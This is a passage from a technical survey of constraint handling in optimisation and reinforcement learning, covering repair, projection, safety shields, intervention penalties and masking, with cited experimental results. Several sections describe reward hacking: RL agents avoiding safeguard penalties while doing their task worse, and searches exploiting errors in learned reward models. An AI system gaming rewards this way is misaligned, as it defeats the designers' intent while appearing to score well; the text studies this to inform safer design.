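The second check matters because fixing one violation can cause another. In the artificial protein problem, where certain letters cannot follow certain others, replacing a letter to remove one forbidden pair can create another with the letter on its other side.

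### Projection

Projection chooses the feasible output closest to the original:

R(x) = the y in F with the smallest distance to x.

When each variable simply has a lower and an upper limit, projection resets any variable that has passed a limit to that limit, which engineers call clipping. For a single linear constraint a·x ≤ b, the formula is

R(x) = x − a × max(0, a·x − b) / ‖a‖².

If two quantities can total at most 10 and the optimiser proposes 8 and 6, their total is 4 too high, so projection subtracts 2 from each.

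For sequences, the distance can be the number of changed letters. In the protein problem, a dynamic programme finds the closest feasible sequence. It works from left to right and records, for each possible letter at the current position, the fewest changes needed so far. With 20 letters and 256 positions, this takes about 100,000 comparisons. The method requires a list of the forbidden pairs. If the only test of feasibility is whether cells express the protein, there is no description of F to project onto.

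Even when the constraints are fully specified, finding the closest feasible output may be as hard as solving the original problem. In that case, practitioners use faster rules that do not guarantee the smallest change.

### Greedy repair in FALCON

*Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a system in which a language model writes solutions to combinatorial problems. A grammar keeps the text well formed, and a repair rule written for each problem removes the remaining violations.

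| Problem | Typical violation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman: shortest tour of all cities | Repeated or missing city | Delete repeats; insert each missing city where it lengthens the tour least |
| Vehicle routing: deliveries with limited capacity | Overloaded vehicle | Split the route at the cheapest point where the first part fits |
| Orienteering: most prizes within a distance limit | Route too long | Drop the stop with the lowest prize per unit of added distance |
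| Maximum independent set: most vertices of a network with no two linked | Two linked vertices | Drop the one with more links inside the set |
| Minimum vertex cover: fewest vertices that touch every link | Untouched link | Add the end that touches more such links |
| Flow-shop scheduling: one job order for all machines | Repeated or missing job | Delete repeats; insert each missing job where the total time is shortest |
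| Job-shop scheduling: each job has its own sequence of machines | Conflicting orders | Reorder every machine's jobs to fit one overall order |

Liu and colleagues require a repair rule to always return a feasible output, leave feasible inputs unchanged, and move an output x a distance of at most α × v(x). Here v(x) is the size of the violation and α is a constant. If the objective changes by at most L per unit of distance, repair can worsen it by at most L × α × v(x). For independent sets, each vertex removed resolves at least one conflict, so a set with three conflicts loses at most three vertices.

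The number of vertices left after repair still depends on which ones the rule removes. Suppose a set contains a hub and four vertices linked only to it. Removing the hub resolves all four conflicts and leaves four vertices, whereas removing the other four leaves only the hub.

The team tested FALCON on 100 instances of each of seven problems. With one sample per instance, every answer was feasible. With eight samples per instance, LLMCoSolver, a sampling baseline without repair, reached 100% feasibility on six of the problems but only 94% on maximum independent set. A correct repair rule guarantees 100% feasibility, so the quality of the answers is more informative. Liu and colleagues measure quality by the optimality gap, the percentage by which an answer falls short of a specialised solver's. With eight samples each, the gap on vehicle routing was 3.68% for FALCON and 4.53% for LLMCoSolver.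 The two systems' language models were also trained differently, so this difference cannot be attributed to repair alone.

Liu and colleagues claim that the version of FALCON that adapts the number of samples to the instance has the best gaps on five of the seven problems. In their results table, it is ahead on all seven among methods that produced any feasible answers. However, it drew about 27 samples per instance on average, while LLMCoSolver drew at most eight.

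Comparing the same model with and without repair is more useful. Adding repair to a model that had only learned to imitate solver output raised the share of feasible vehicle-routing answers from 59% to 100% and lowered the average gap from 6.02% to 5.72%. With the fully trained model, repair raised feasibility from 85% to 100% and the average gap from 3.41% to 3.52%. These averages probably leave out infeasible answers, because the table lists a gap of zero for a model that produced no feasible answers. If so, the averages with and without repair cover different instances and do not isolate repair's effect on the gap.

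Across the seven problems, the average loss of quality rose with the frequency of repair, with a correlation of 0.912. It would rise even if every repair reduced quality by the same amount. About 3% of answers needed repair in the travelling-salesman and flow-shop problems, and 13% to 19% in vehicle routing and job-shop scheduling. Because at least 81% of the fully trained model's answers to each problem were already feasible, the main results provide little evidence about generators whose outputs are mostly infeasible. The objectives, such as tour length, were also known exactly, so there was no proxy error to exploit.

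### Repair by local search

Writing a repair rule for every problem takes expertise. Feasibility Jump, which Luteberget and Sartor introduced in 2023, is a general search method for problems with linear constraints, including those whose variables must be whole numbers. It minimises a weighted sum of violations,

F_w(x) = Σ wᵢ × max(0, aᵢ·x − bᵢ),

with every weight wᵢ starting at 1. For each variable, the method computes the new value that would reduce this sum most if all other variables stayed fixed. It then makes the best such change among up to 25 promising variables. If no single change helps, it adds 1 to the weight of every violated constraint, picks one of those constraints at random and changes the most favourable variable in it. The rising weights resemble Lagrange multipliers, but the sum contains no reward.

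Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, started this search from a language model's answer. Their two problems were minor-embedding (fitting a network of variables onto the sparse wiring of a quantum annealing chip) and colouring a network with three colours so that no linked vertices match. Most of the model's answers were infeasible. Even with eight samples, it directly solved only 23.4% of the solvable embedding instances and 6.84% of the solvable colouring instances. The table shows how many solvable instances had a feasible solution after up to 30 seconds of search.

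| Starting point | Minor-embedding | Three-colouring |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.16% | 94.98% |
| Fine-tuned model, one sample | 87.32% | 94.80% |
| Fine-tuned model, eight samples | 91.40% | 98.56% |

A single answer was no more useful than a random start. With eight samples, the success rate rose by about four percentage points, and the average search time for colouring fell from 2.12 to 0.96 seconds. The success rates include answers that were already feasible, so part of the gain did not come from repair.

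Even with the best starting points, Feasibility Jump found no feasible solution within the time limit for almost 9% of the solvable embedding instances, so a designer needs a fallback such as discarding the candidate.

The search for feasibility ignores the objective, so errors in a proxy cannot affect it, but it also does nothing to preserve a good score. For minor-embedding, Wang and colleagues added a second phase that removes hardware nodes from the solution and accepts a change only if the result is still feasible and uses fewer nodes. They could count the nodes exactly, but with a learned objective this phase would search for high proxy scores inside F and could exploit the proxy's errors, as any other search over proxy scores could.

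### Why the repaired output needs a new score

If a search repairs x but keeps the score of the original, it overrates the result by

p(x) − t(R(x)) = [p(x) − p(R(x))] + [p(R(x)) − t(R(x))].

Rescoring removes the first bracket, which is the proxy score lost in the repair, but not the second, which is the proxy's error at a feasible output.

Suppose a design has two settings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 2, and x₁ may not exceed 1. The true value is x₁ − x₂², so the best feasible design is (1, 0), with a value of 1. The proxy is exact inside the feasible set F, but when x₁ exceeds 1 it adds a false bonus of 4(x₁ − 1)x₂. A search that uses the scores from before clipping will choose (2, 2), where the proxy gives 6. Clipping changes this design to (1, 2), which has a true value of −3. It corrects x₁ but keeps the value of x₂, which the search chose only because of the proxy's error outside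 F. With rescoring, the proxy scores the clipped design, so (2, 2) receives −3 and the highest available score is 1, the value of the best feasible design.

Keeping the score from before repair can also reduce quality when the objective is exact. Suppose one sample for the independent-set problem is a valid set of 40 vertices, and another has 60 vertices, of which repair leaves 30. Choosing by size before repair selects the second sample, so the final set has 30 vertices instead of 40. Liu and colleagues use this order in their proof of FALCON's overall quality, repairing only the sample with the best objective. The bound remains valid because it includes the selected sample's violation, but selecting on the unrepaired objective favours samples with large violations. Repairing every sample before choosing avoids this and would add little time, since repair took less than 0.5% of FALCON's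 running time.

The bound on lost quality is also less informative when the objective is a learned proxy. In the one-variable example where the proxy wrongly rises with slope 5 beyond x = 1, clipping x = 2 back to 1 lowers the proxy score from 6 to 1. The bound correctly allows for this loss of 5, but the lost points came from the proxy's error.

Rescoring alone does not prevent exploitation, as D′ in the table of invented candidates showed.

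### Lamarckian and Baldwinian repair

An evolutionary search makes new candidates by altering earlier ones, so the designer must decide whether the original or the repaired version of a candidate becomes a parent. Lamarckian repair, named after Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life, writes the repaired version back into the population. Baldwinian repair keeps the original, x, in the population but gives it the score of its repaired version, p(R(x)). In either case, the final result must be R(x), because x is infeasible.

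If clipping enforces the limit x ≤ 1, Lamarckian repair replaces candidates at 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9 with 1 and loses the differences between them. A mutation that lowers the value by 0.2 then produces 0.8, a new feasible design. Baldwinian repair keeps the three original values but scores each as if it were 1. The same mutation produces 0.9, 1.3 and 1.7, and the last two are still scored as 1. Selection cannot distinguish between stored values above the limit, so they may drift further from the design that earns their score.

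Baldwinian repair has an advantage when a good feasible region lies beyond an infeasible gap. It stores the unrepaired candidate, so changes that repair would undo individually can accumulate until together they form a feasible design. Under Lamarckian repair, each generation starts from the repaired version, which lacks those changes.

If they rescore candidates after repair, both approaches prevent the proxy's arbitrary scores outside F from affecting the search. Neither corrects the proxy's errors inside F, and Lamarckian repair concentrates the population wherever the repair rule places candidates.

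### How a repair rule steers the search

In a continuous design space, projection always moves an infeasible design to the boundary of F. If the closest feasible point lay inside the boundary, a small step back towards the original design would still be feasible and closer. With many variables, this affects most designs. If each of 20 variables has an independent 10% chance of passing its limit, clipping leaves 88% of designs with at least one variable exactly at a limit. Near the boundary, the proxy's training data contains measured designs on only one side.

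Padhye, Mittal and Deb (2015), in *Feasibility Preserving Constraint-Handling Strategies for Real Parameter Evolutionary Optimization*, compare rules for returning variables to their permitted range. They expect clipping to work well when the optimum lies on a limit of that range, but warn that it reduces the diversity of the population. Drawing a new value at random from the whole range preserves diversity but discards the information in the candidate.

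Padhye and colleagues propose a compromise that draws a point on the line from the infeasible candidate back towards its parent, with the highest probability at the limit. The further the candidate overshot, the more widely the draw is spread. Suppose the parent is 0.9 inside the limit and the repaired point must lie between the two. With the recommended setting, after an overshoot of 0.1, half of the repaired points lie within about 0.1 of the limit. After an overshoot of 1, half lie within 0.4, close to the 0.45 of a uniform draw. They report that, in test problems with known formulas as objectives and up to 500 variables, this approach located the optimum, while rules that favoured particular regions performed poorly.

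With a learned proxy, the repair rule also determines which unfamiliar outputs the proxy has to score. Suppose an engineer repairs every forbidden pair in a protein sequence by replacing the second amino acid with alanine, which may follow any other. A random sequence with 25 forbidden pairs would gain up to 25 alanines, about a tenth of its length. If few training proteins contain that much alanine, the proxy must extrapolate for nearly every repaired candidate. If it also overrates alanine, candidates with more violations score higher after repair, so the search favours them. Rescoring does not help, because the repaired sequence is the one the proxy overrates.

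An engineer might instead try several feasible repairs and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The optimiser's curse then inflates that score before the main search compares the repair with other candidates. The inflation is smaller when the repairs are similar.

### Choosing from a menu of repairs

Some systems already have a list of permitted modifications. A travel site, for example, can add a checked bag to a ticket or switch it to a refundable fare. Repair-Augmented Constraint Learning (RACL), which Wang (2026) introduced in *Repair Before Veto*, chooses from such a list using a learned preference score. Each candidate comes with known hard requirements, a budget b and a minimum acceptable score τ. RACL accepts the candidate if

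max p(r(x)) ≥ τ,

where the maximum covers every modification r that makes the candidate feasible and costs no more than b. Leaving the candidate unchanged counts as one of the modifications. The preference model scores r(x), so rescoring is part of the rule.

The hardest test used American airline ticket records from 2016. These records do not cover baggage, refundability or customers' decisions about repairs, so Wang added the repair attributes, budgets and labels. Wang therefore knew the true preferences, while the model had to learn them from feasible, unmodified tickets.

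Of 15,000 test cases, 4,039 were infeasible as presented but would have been acceptable after an affordable modification. Wang calls rejecting such a case a false veto. Wang also measures decision regret, the average difference in true value between the best option in a set and the one the method selected.

| Method | False vetoes out of 4,039 | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every infeasible candidate | 4,039 | 0.1591 |
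| Soft penalty for violations | 1,343 | 0.0870 |
| Classifier without repair search | 456 | 0.0549 |
| Classifier with repair search | about 1,064 | 0.0296 |
| RACL, fixed calibration | 565 | 0.0540 |
| RACL, calibration tuned on validation data | 10 | 0.0563 |

Outright rejection loses all 4,039 cases by definition, so its regret is more informative. Its regret is nearly three times that of the tuned RACL and more than five times that of the classifier with repair search.

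Wang describes the classifier with repair search as the strongest repair-search baseline. It made about 100 times as many false vetoes as the tuned RACL but had roughly half the regret. The classifier without repair search rejected fewer good cases than both that baseline and RACL with its fixed calibration, but it only predicts whether to accept a candidate and does not show how to make an infeasible one feasible.

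The figure of 10 depends on how Wang tuned the method. He chose the calibration with the fewest false vetoes on validation data and used regret only to break ties. A rule that accepts everything makes no false vetoes, so the count is meaningful only alongside the other measures. The tuning slightly increased regret and lowered the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate acceptable from unacceptable cases, from 0.963 to 0.925. In Wang's weighted comparison, RACL is preferable to the classifier with repair search if the false-veto rate is given more than about a tenth of the weight given to regret. RACL performed much worse when the menu lacked many useful modifications.

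Unlike the FALCON and Feasibility Jump experiments, this test could reveal some of the harm from a faulty score, because RACL maximises a learned score and the true values are available. The regret of 0.0563 shows that RACL still made some poor choices even though its repairs were feasible. But regret combines every kind of ranking error, so it does not show how often RACL chose a modification because its learned score was too high.

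## Repair during reinforcement learning

A search that repairs finished outputs must keep either the original or the repaired version. Reinforcement learning involves the same choice during training. It adjusts a policy, usually a neural network that chooses an action in each state, according to the rewards that follow. If a safeguard corrects an infeasible action before it takes effect, the reward results from the corrected action, and the developer must decide which action the policy should learn from. With some choices, the policy keeps proposing infeasible actions indefinitely, and the safeguard has to correct every one.

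### Safe actions and corrections

An action can be infeasible even if it breaks no constraint immediately, because it can make a later violation unavoidable. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it still has that speed 9 metres from a wall, it will crash whatever the driver does. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts an action as safe only if the system stays within its limits afterwards and at least one safe action remains available at every later step. This ensures that an agent that starts in a safe state always has a safe action available.

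The checker may reject some safe actions, but it must never approve an unsafe one. To guarantee this, engineers need a model of the system that covers every disturbance that can occur, such as the strongest gust of wind.

When the checker rejects an action, the safeguard can use replacement or projection. Replacement executes a safe action that need not resemble the rejected one, such as a randomly chosen safe action or the output of a failsafe controller that engineers have already proved safe. Projection executes the safe action closest to the rejected one.

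Projection makes the agent try actions at the limit disproportionately often, just as clipping gathers designs there, whereas random replacement spreads the corrected actions evenly over the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues also found that an action at the limit often leaves few safe actions for the next step, so several rejected proposals in a row can quickly reduce the agent's choices.

A random replacement may be safe but perform poorly. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) choose the replacement by its predicted performance. Their safeguard simulates safe continuations in a model of the environment and uses the results to update the estimated values of actions. In gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares, even short simulations could be enough to identify the best path. If the predictions came from a learned reward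 model, this search would favour replacements that the model overrates, just as choosing the highest-scoring of several repairs does.

### Four kinds of training record

Reinforcement learning algorithms learn from records of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to fill in the record when the safeguard has intervened. In all four, the next state is the one that followed the executed action.

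| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Original action | Proposed | Reward of the executed action |
| Original action with penalty | Proposed | Reward of the executed action, minus a penalty |
| Corrected action | Executed | Reward of the executed action |
| Both | One record for each action | With the penalty for the proposed action, without it for the executed one |

Storing the original action with the score of its repaired version resembles Baldwinian repair, while storing the repaired action itself resembles Lamarckian repair.

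The corrected action is an accurate record of what happened, but learning from it does not suit every algorithm. On-policy algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) assume that the current policy produced the actions they learn from, but the safeguard may execute actions that the policy would almost never choose. Off-policy algorithms such as TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) can also learn from actions that the current policy did not produce.

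*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) considers what reward a rejected action should receive. One option is to give it the reward earned by the action that replaced it. The policy may then keep preferring the unsafe action, because proposing it leads to good results, so the safeguard has to stay active after training.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents trained with a safeguard did not learn the constraint if they received no feedback about blocked actions. When they then acted without the safeguard, they performed worse and committed more violations than agents that had trained without one. Giving agents a reward of −100 for each blocked action improved their learning.

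### Action aliasing

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, use the term action aliasing for cases where projection turns many unsafe actions into the same safe one. Suppose an agent makes a single decision that consists of two numbers, u₁ between 0 and 3 and u₂ between −3 and 3. An action is safe if u₁ ≤ 1, and the reward is

r = −(u₁ − 0.5)² − u₂².

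The best action is (0.5, 0), which lies inside the safe set and has a reward of 0. The policy proposes (3, 2), which projection changes to (1, 2), giving a reward of −4.25. Proposals of (2, 2) and (1.1, 2) also become (1, 2), so moving u₁ towards the safe set makes no difference to the reward. Bringing u₂ closer to zero does raise the reward, so training shifts the proposal to (3, 0). The safeguard then executes (1, 0), which gives a reward of −0.25. Training never reaches (0.5, 0), and the safeguard has to intervene every time.

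Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates an action's value, the total reward that will follow it, and training adjusts the policy to raise this estimate. How aliasing affects this calculation depends on whether the developer treats the safeguard as part of the environment or the policy.

If the safeguard belongs to the environment, the critic learns from proposed actions and the rewards that follow them. In the example, an accurate critic would learn the function

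q(u₁, u₂) = −(min(u₁, 1) − 0.5)² − u₂².

This function is flat in u₁ beyond the limit. At (3, 2) its gradient is (0, −4), so it trains the policy to lower u₂ but provides no signal for changing u₁.

If the safeguard is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions. At (1, 2) its gradient is (−1, −4), which correctly shows that a lower u₁ would be better. But to get the gradient at the policy's own output, training multiplies this one by the projection's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The rows are (0, 0) and (0, 1), because a small change in u₁ beyond the limit doesn't change the projected action. The matrix has rank 1 instead of 2, and the product is again (0, −4). At a corner of the safe set, where several limits apply at once, the Jacobian has even lower rank.

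Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. Training is also identical for some algorithms. A2C (advantage actor-critic), for example, draws its actions at random and uses a critic that evaluates states instead of actions, so from the same starting point it makes the same updates wherever the safeguard is placed.

The two arrangements do differ for TD3, whose policy outputs a single action for each state. If the safeguard is in the policy, the rank-deficient Jacobian affects every update that involves a projected action. If it is in the environment, the problem depends on the critic's accuracy, because a critic that smooths over the bend at the limit may leave a slight, erroneous slope beyond it that helps guide the policy inwards.

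Random replacement also gives all unsafe proposals the same expected reward, but that reward is usually much lower. In the example, it is the average over all safe actions, about −3.1. A proposal just inside the limit, (0.9, 0), earns −0.16. One just outside, (1.1, 0), earns −0.25 with projection and −3.1 on average with random replacement. Random replacement therefore gives an agent that tries both a much stronger signal to stay inside the limit.

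### Penalties on interventions

A penalty on the distance between the proposed action u and the executed action u′ can restore the missing signal:

h = w × ‖u − u′‖²,

where w is the penalty weight. With w = 0.5, the proposal (3, 2) costs 2, (2, 2) costs 0.5 and (1.1, 2) costs 0.005, so the penalised reward rises as u₁ approaches the limit. A constant penalty would cost the same for all three, so it helps only if some of the agent's trial actions fall inside the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained with distance-based penalties often outperformed those trained with constant ones.

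If the safeguard is part of the environment, the developer can subtract h from the reward. This does not solve the problem if the safeguard is part of the policy, because the critic's gradient still passes through the rank-deficient Jacobian. In that case, developers have added h directly to the policy's training loss. This per-sample loss acts on the proposal itself, but it falls to zero once the proposal reaches the boundary, so it cannot move the policy further inside.

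Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, an additional network that estimates the discounted sum of present and future penalties for a proposed action. An action at the limit incurs no penalty itself, but if it leads to a correction with a penalty of 2 at the next step, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step, the critic's estimate is 1.8. An action further inside the limit may avoid that correction, so the critic can guide the policy into the interior.

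### Replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues tested the corrections on two simulated tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor drone restricted to a vertical plane. They used five algorithms and trained each configuration with ten random seeds. The rewards were known formulas.

No safeguarded agent violated a constraint. The definition of a safe action guarantees this if the model of the system is correct, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation worked. Without a safeguard, the three algorithms with continuous actions had violation rates of 94% to 96% in deployment on the quadrotor task, while PPO with discrete actions had no violations.

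When the team stored the original action without a penalty, random replacement earned the highest average reward on the quadrotor, ahead of projection and masking, which removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. With TD3, however, masking earned the most. Random replacement also needed fewer interventions than projection. With SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy algorithm, the safeguard corrected 5% of the trained agent's actions under random replacement and 52% under projection. The stronger signal from random replacement may explain this, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

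Storing the original action with a penalty gave the highest average reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. A constant penalty was enough. But results differed greatly between algorithms, as these figures from the trained quadrotor agents show. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm and correction | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty | Interventions without penalty | Interventions with penalty |
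|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete; projection | −0.34 | −0.24 | 46% | 2% |
| PPO, discrete; failsafe replacement | −0.34 | −0.19 | 41% | 1% |
| PPO, continuous; projection | −0.31 | −0.33 | 47% | 44% |
| PPO, continuous; failsafe replacement | −0.27 | −0.31 | 27% | 8% |
| TD3; random replacement | −0.19 | −0.21 | 12% | 13% |
| SAC; projection | −0.20 | −0.19 | 52% | 49% |

The penalty helped discrete PPO considerably. In the other rows, reward changed little, falling slightly for continuous PPO and TD3.

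Storing the corrected action worked badly with PPO, as expected for an on-policy algorithm. With random replacement, the safeguard still corrected more than 80% of the trained quadrotor agents' actions, compared with 2% (discrete) and 23% (continuous) when the team stored the original action. Averaged over all five algorithms, storing the corrected action improved results under projection but worsened them under replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because projection changes actions less, so the policy is more likely to have produced the corrected action itself. They recommend the penalised record where possible, and storing the corrected action only for off-policy algorithms.

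They also warn that the penalty may need careful tuning in other environments, or could fail altogether because of reward hacking. An agent can avoid every penalty by staying where the safeguard never needs to act, even if it cannot do its task there. This failure would arise because avoiding interventions is not the same as doing the task well. It would not involve an error in a learned model, since the penalty is calculated exactly.

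### Where to put the safeguard

Markgraf and colleagues used projection throughout and varied both where the safeguard was placed and which remedy for aliasing they used. They kept the pendulum and quadrotor tasks and added two more. In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal with at least one obstacle in its way. In the energy task, an agent controlled a building's battery and heat pump to keep the temperature steady and the electricity bill low. All four rewards were known formulas. The team tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, with seven training runs for each setting.

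The table gives average returns for TD3, using the best of the four weights for each method that has a weight. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Task | Environment, no penalty | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, per-sample loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
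| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Placing the safeguard in the policy without a remedy was clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, and several of those training runs failed to converge. This fits the theory that the rank-deficient Jacobian does more damage than an imperfectly flat critic. Both the per-sample loss and the penalty critic improved the average return on all four tasks.

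The penalty critic did better on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, where actions that perform well are mostly also safe. The per-sample loss did better in navigation, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles and the best safe action is usually on the boundary of the safe set. The per-sample loss cannot move the policy further inside that set, but it does not need to when the best action is on the boundary.

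The standard deviations of these returns range from about 5 to 23, so small differences mean little. The methods with a weight also have an advantage because their weight was the best of four by test return, and the optimiser's curse applies to this choice too. Markgraf and colleagues ran significance tests, and on each task at least one of the two improved policy versions matched or beat the environment version with a penalty.

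Differentiating through the projection took 3 to 12 times as much computation as treating the safeguard as part of the environment. The increase was smallest in navigation, where the projection problem is simplest. Adding a penalty to the reward took no measurable extra time.

Some of the penalty results support the warning from Krasowski and colleagues, as the agents avoided interventions but did their tasks worse. In the energy task, with the safeguard in the environment, a penalty weight of 2 reduced TD3's interventions from 17 per episode to none but also lowered its return from −16.1 to −20.9. On the pendulum, TD3 needed almost no interventions even without a penalty, and a weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5.

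With A2C, the penalty failed in a different way on the navigation task. It was meant to reduce interventions, but as its weight rose from 0 to 2, interventions increased from 57 to 100 per episode and the return fell from −19.5 to −56.1. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulties in this task to the conflict between performance and safety, and to A2C's already strong results without a penalty. On the pendulum task, a weight of 0.5 improved A2C's return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 improved it only to −156.

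### Known and learned rewards

The critic in these experiments was a learned model, but its errors are easier to correct than those of a fixed reward model. If the critic overrates an action, the policy takes that action, the environment returns the true reward, and training can lower the estimate. When a fixed reward model supplies the reward, taking an overrated action returns the same inflated score. TD3 also uses the lower of two critics' estimates to counteract overestimation.

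The comparisons by Krasowski and colleagues and by Markgraf and colleagues are therefore evidence about how to enforce constraints and learn under them, but not about which correction or training record would best limit exploitation of a learned reward model. A limited literature search found no experiment that repeats either comparison with a learned reward.

According to Krasowski and colleagues, one reason to keep hard constraints out of a learned reward is that people find it difficult to convey safety rules through feedback on behaviour, particularly rules that apply only under certain conditions or rarely come into play. A separate safeguard avoids this difficulty but does not correct the reward model's other errors.

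In the two-number example, suppose a reward model wrongly adds 4u₁ to the true reward. The safe action with the highest score is then (1, 0), which scores 3.75 but has a true reward of −0.25. Projection sends any proposal with u₁ > 1 and u₂ = 0 to this action. An intervention penalty trains the policy to propose (1, 0) directly. The penalty is then zero because the safeguard has nothing to correct. The policy still doesn't choose the better action (0.5, 0), because the reward model scores it at only 2.

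## Masking and filtered sampling

A safeguard that projects or replaces actions intervenes after the policy has proposed something infeasible. Designers can also have the proxy score only feasible candidates. Rejection sampling draws complete outputs from the generator and discards those that the checker rejects. Masking removes infeasible choices during generation, before the generator picks one. With an exact checker, both methods, like repair with rescoring, remove the influence of the proxy's scores outside the feasible set F but not its errors inside F.

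### The arithmetic of scarcity

Rejection sampling usually ends with best-of-n selection among the feasible samples. If Z is the feasible fraction, a batch of N samples contains no feasible output with probability (1 − Z)^N. When Z is 1%, 53% of 64-sample batches contain no feasible output and another 34% contain exactly one, so the proxy can be used to choose between feasible outputs in only 13% of batches. A batch of 1,000 contains ten feasible outputs on average. Liu and colleagues give a formula by which a designer needs 459 samples at this feasible fraction to be 99% sure of at least one feasible output. If a batch has none, the designer must draw again or repair one of the failures.

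Real feasible fractions can be even lower. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 test scripts for SQLite, a database engine, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only two followed the required grammar, the set of rules that defines which strings are valid. At that rate, getting 100 valid scripts would take about 25,000 attempts.

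If the checker is slow and the proxy is fast, the designer can score all the candidates first and then check them from the highest score down, stopping at the first that passes. This gives the same result as filtering first. With 1,000 candidates and a feasible fraction of 1%, it takes about 100 checks instead of 1,000 if feasibility is unrelated to the score, but the two are often related. In *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to imitate solutions to routing and other problems. Most of its infeasible answers slightly exceeded a limit in a way that favoured the objective, for example by travelling a little too far. Candidates like these would rank near the top, so the designer would need more checks to find one that passes.

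### The KL cost of feasibility

Filtering also changes which outputs the proxy has to judge. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, familiar from the 2022 over-optimisation experiment, gives the size of the change. For a move from distribution P to distribution Q, it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) × log[Q(x) / P(x)].

The KL divergence of the constrained distribution Q from the base model is the average, over outputs drawn from Q, of the logarithm of each output's probability under Q divided by its probability under the base model. Rejection sampling multiplies the probability of every feasible output by 1/Z, where Z is the fraction of the base model's outputs that are feasible. The divergence is therefore log(1/Z), as Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. If 1% of outputs are feasible, the divergence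 is 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) before the reward model is used to select any outputs.

Choosing the best of n feasible outputs adds at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound derived in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). For ten outputs this is 1.4 nats, which brings the total to about 6.0. The two amounts add up because, for any distribution R that contains only feasible outputs,

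KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖Q) + log(1/Z),

where Q is the generator's distribution P conditioned on feasibility.

Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs without any constraint gives a bound of 5.9 nats, almost the same total. As long as several candidates pass the filter, the total stays near log N − 1 whatever the feasible fraction, because a stricter constraint leaves fewer candidates for the proxy to rank. A generator that produces only feasible outputs removes this limit. If it samples correctly from Q, the best of 1,000 has a bound of 4.6 + 5.9 = 10.5 nats.

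The 4.6 nats matter when the proxy's training data came from the unconstrained generator. Suppose developers train a reward model on 100,000 pairs of replies, and 1% of replies are feasible. Only about ten pairs then compare two feasible replies, the only kind of comparison needed after filtering. Because feasible replies are a hundredth of the data, the proxy's average squared error could also be up to 100 times as high on them as on all replies. Best-of-ten selection raises an output's probability by at most a factor of ten, so the expected squared error on the selected reply could be up to 1,000 times the average over all replies.

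Those are upper limits, because the divergence measures how unusual feasible outputs are for the generator, and the proxy may still score an unusual output accurately. A protein proxy's training examples are all feasible, so conditioning on feasibility brings a random generator's sequences closer to that data rather than further from it.

### Masking token by token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Grammar-constrained decoding applies a mask to that distribution. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), an incremental parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens to sum to one. If the parser allows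 a token only when some valid completion exists, every finished output is valid.

Masking needs access to the model's next-token probabilities. The masks also take work to compute, because vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens and token boundaries rarely match the symbols of a grammar. Park et al. report in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that existing algorithms needed tens of minutes to preprocess common grammars, and that their own was about 18 times faster. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that the mismatch between tokens and grammar symbols can also significantly lower accuracy on the task.

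### How masking distorts probabilities

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. A continuation of A is feasible with probability 0.01, and every continuation of B is feasible. Feasible outputs that start with A then have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that start with B have 0.1. Sampling correctly conditioned on feasibility would therefore start with B about 92% of the time (0.1/0.109). A mask allows both tokens, since either can lead to a feasible output, so masked sampling still starts with B only 10% of the time.

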